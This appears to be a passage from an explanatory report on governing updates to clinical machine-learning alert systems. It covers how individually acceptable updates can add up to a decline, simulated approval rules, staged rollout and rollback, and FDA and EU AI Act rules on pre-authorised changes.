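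The researchers simulated a programme that refers people to preventive heart care. The risk threshold for referral started at 10% and was adjusted after every 100 patients to keep referrals at about 30%. The threshold settled near 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8). The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points.

They have tested the method only in simulations, where the software referred everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. On the ward, the method would measure the effect of alerts for patients with about a 25% risk, which may be quite different from the effect at 70%. The hospital would also have to keep every old version of the software working to calculate the scores.

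### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

Suppose the ward approves an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them rises. The rule allows some loss on one measure because a model can't always improve on both. But if the ward compares each update only with the previous version, quality can decline over a series of approved updates.

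| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.00% | 92.00% | |
| First update | 67.50% | 93.25% | Acceptable |
| Second update | 68.75% | 90.75% | Acceptable |
| Third update | 66.25% | 92.00% | Acceptable |
| Fourth update | 67.50% | 89.50% | Acceptable |

After four acceptable updates, both figures are 2.5 points lower than at the start. Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep", which can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) argues that the risk is greater for software because developers can change it so quickly. A developer who intends no harm may submit such a series of updates by repeatedly simplifying a model to make it cheaper.

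They simulated several approval rules, all with the 5-point margin. In one simulation, the proposed updates declined as the ward's do. In another, they improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Rule | Declining proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
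| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the original system prevents performance from falling far below where it started, but it allows later updates to lose what earlier ones gained. Only the last rule did well in both simulations.

The rule's error budget deals with repeated testing. If a developer submits 20 useless updates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The rule therefore limits the total chance of bad approvals within a period. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the period. A variant gives the developer a larger budget after a clearly superior update.

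The strict rule slows down good updates slightly. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.1% when each proposal was compared only with the latest version.

The strict rule failed when conditions kept changing which version was better, because updates that were worse on average could look better for a while and win approval. The final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with the 77.3% the original model would have had. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies rules that limit errors when the data shift. This matters because drift is the main reason to update a model. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the whole system every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

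Their tests also assume that the outcome data are correct and representative. Whichever rule it used, a ward that compared versions by nurses' marks could approve a worse version because the marks didn't show the decline.

### Releasing an update and going back

A hospital can limit the damage from a bad update by first using it for only some patients. If a ward uses the new version for a quarter of its patients, it should expect about 35 alerts a month, or eight a week. If there are 25 in the first week, something is probably wrong, perhaps a feature in the wrong unit, and three quarters of the patients were never exposed to the fault. A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to detect than a gross fault like this. The trial group has only about 25 deteriorations a month, so after three months the estimate of the new version's sensitivity is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points either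 way.

Staff also need to know when to distrust the system. The Mayo Clinic's team sends clinicians messages in four colours. Blue means everything is working, and green means there is a minor change, such as a new screen layout. Yellow means there may be a problem, such as day-old scores, and clinicians decide how far to rely on them. Red means clinicians must not use the tool until the team has repaired it.

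To go back to the old version, the hospital needs that version's parameters, its alert threshold and the code that prepared its inputs. If the system learns by storing cases, as iRAG does, the hospital also needs a copy of the store from before the update. If the hospital made the update because a new treatment had made the old version inaccurate, going back restores that inaccuracy. Switching off the alerts may then be safer, provided nurses still make the checks they made before the alerts existed.

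### What US and EU law allow

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs further FDA approval before making significant changes to an approved high-risk device. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer can make the changes described in an authorised predetermined change control plan without a new submission if the device remains safe and effective.

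The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The National Law Review explains that the guidance covers both changes that people make and "continuous learning", in which the software changes itself.

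Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also could not be worse than the previous version by more than an allowed margin for subgroups of patients. The fixed targets guard against a gradual decline in overall accuracy. But the subgroup check compares each version only with the one before it, so over many updates it could allow the kind of decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon describe.

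Few AI-enabled devices have these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study that found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had one. The report doesn't give the number of plans that allow automatic learning, so it doesn't show whether any of the 43 devices learns continuously. A plan also only permits changes, which the manufacturer may never make.

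The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and credit-scoring systems but not systems used only for military purposes. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. This requirement covers some of the self-confirming advice described earlier, but the Act does not require a particular method, such as a comparison group.

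Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. According to a July 2026 National Law Review article, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

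The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider has to define future changes to its model. A promise to retrain every quarter on new outcomes, with fixed limits on accuracy, may be enough. If the model changes after every nurse's click, the provider would have to describe the limits of those changes in advance, without being able to list the possible results.
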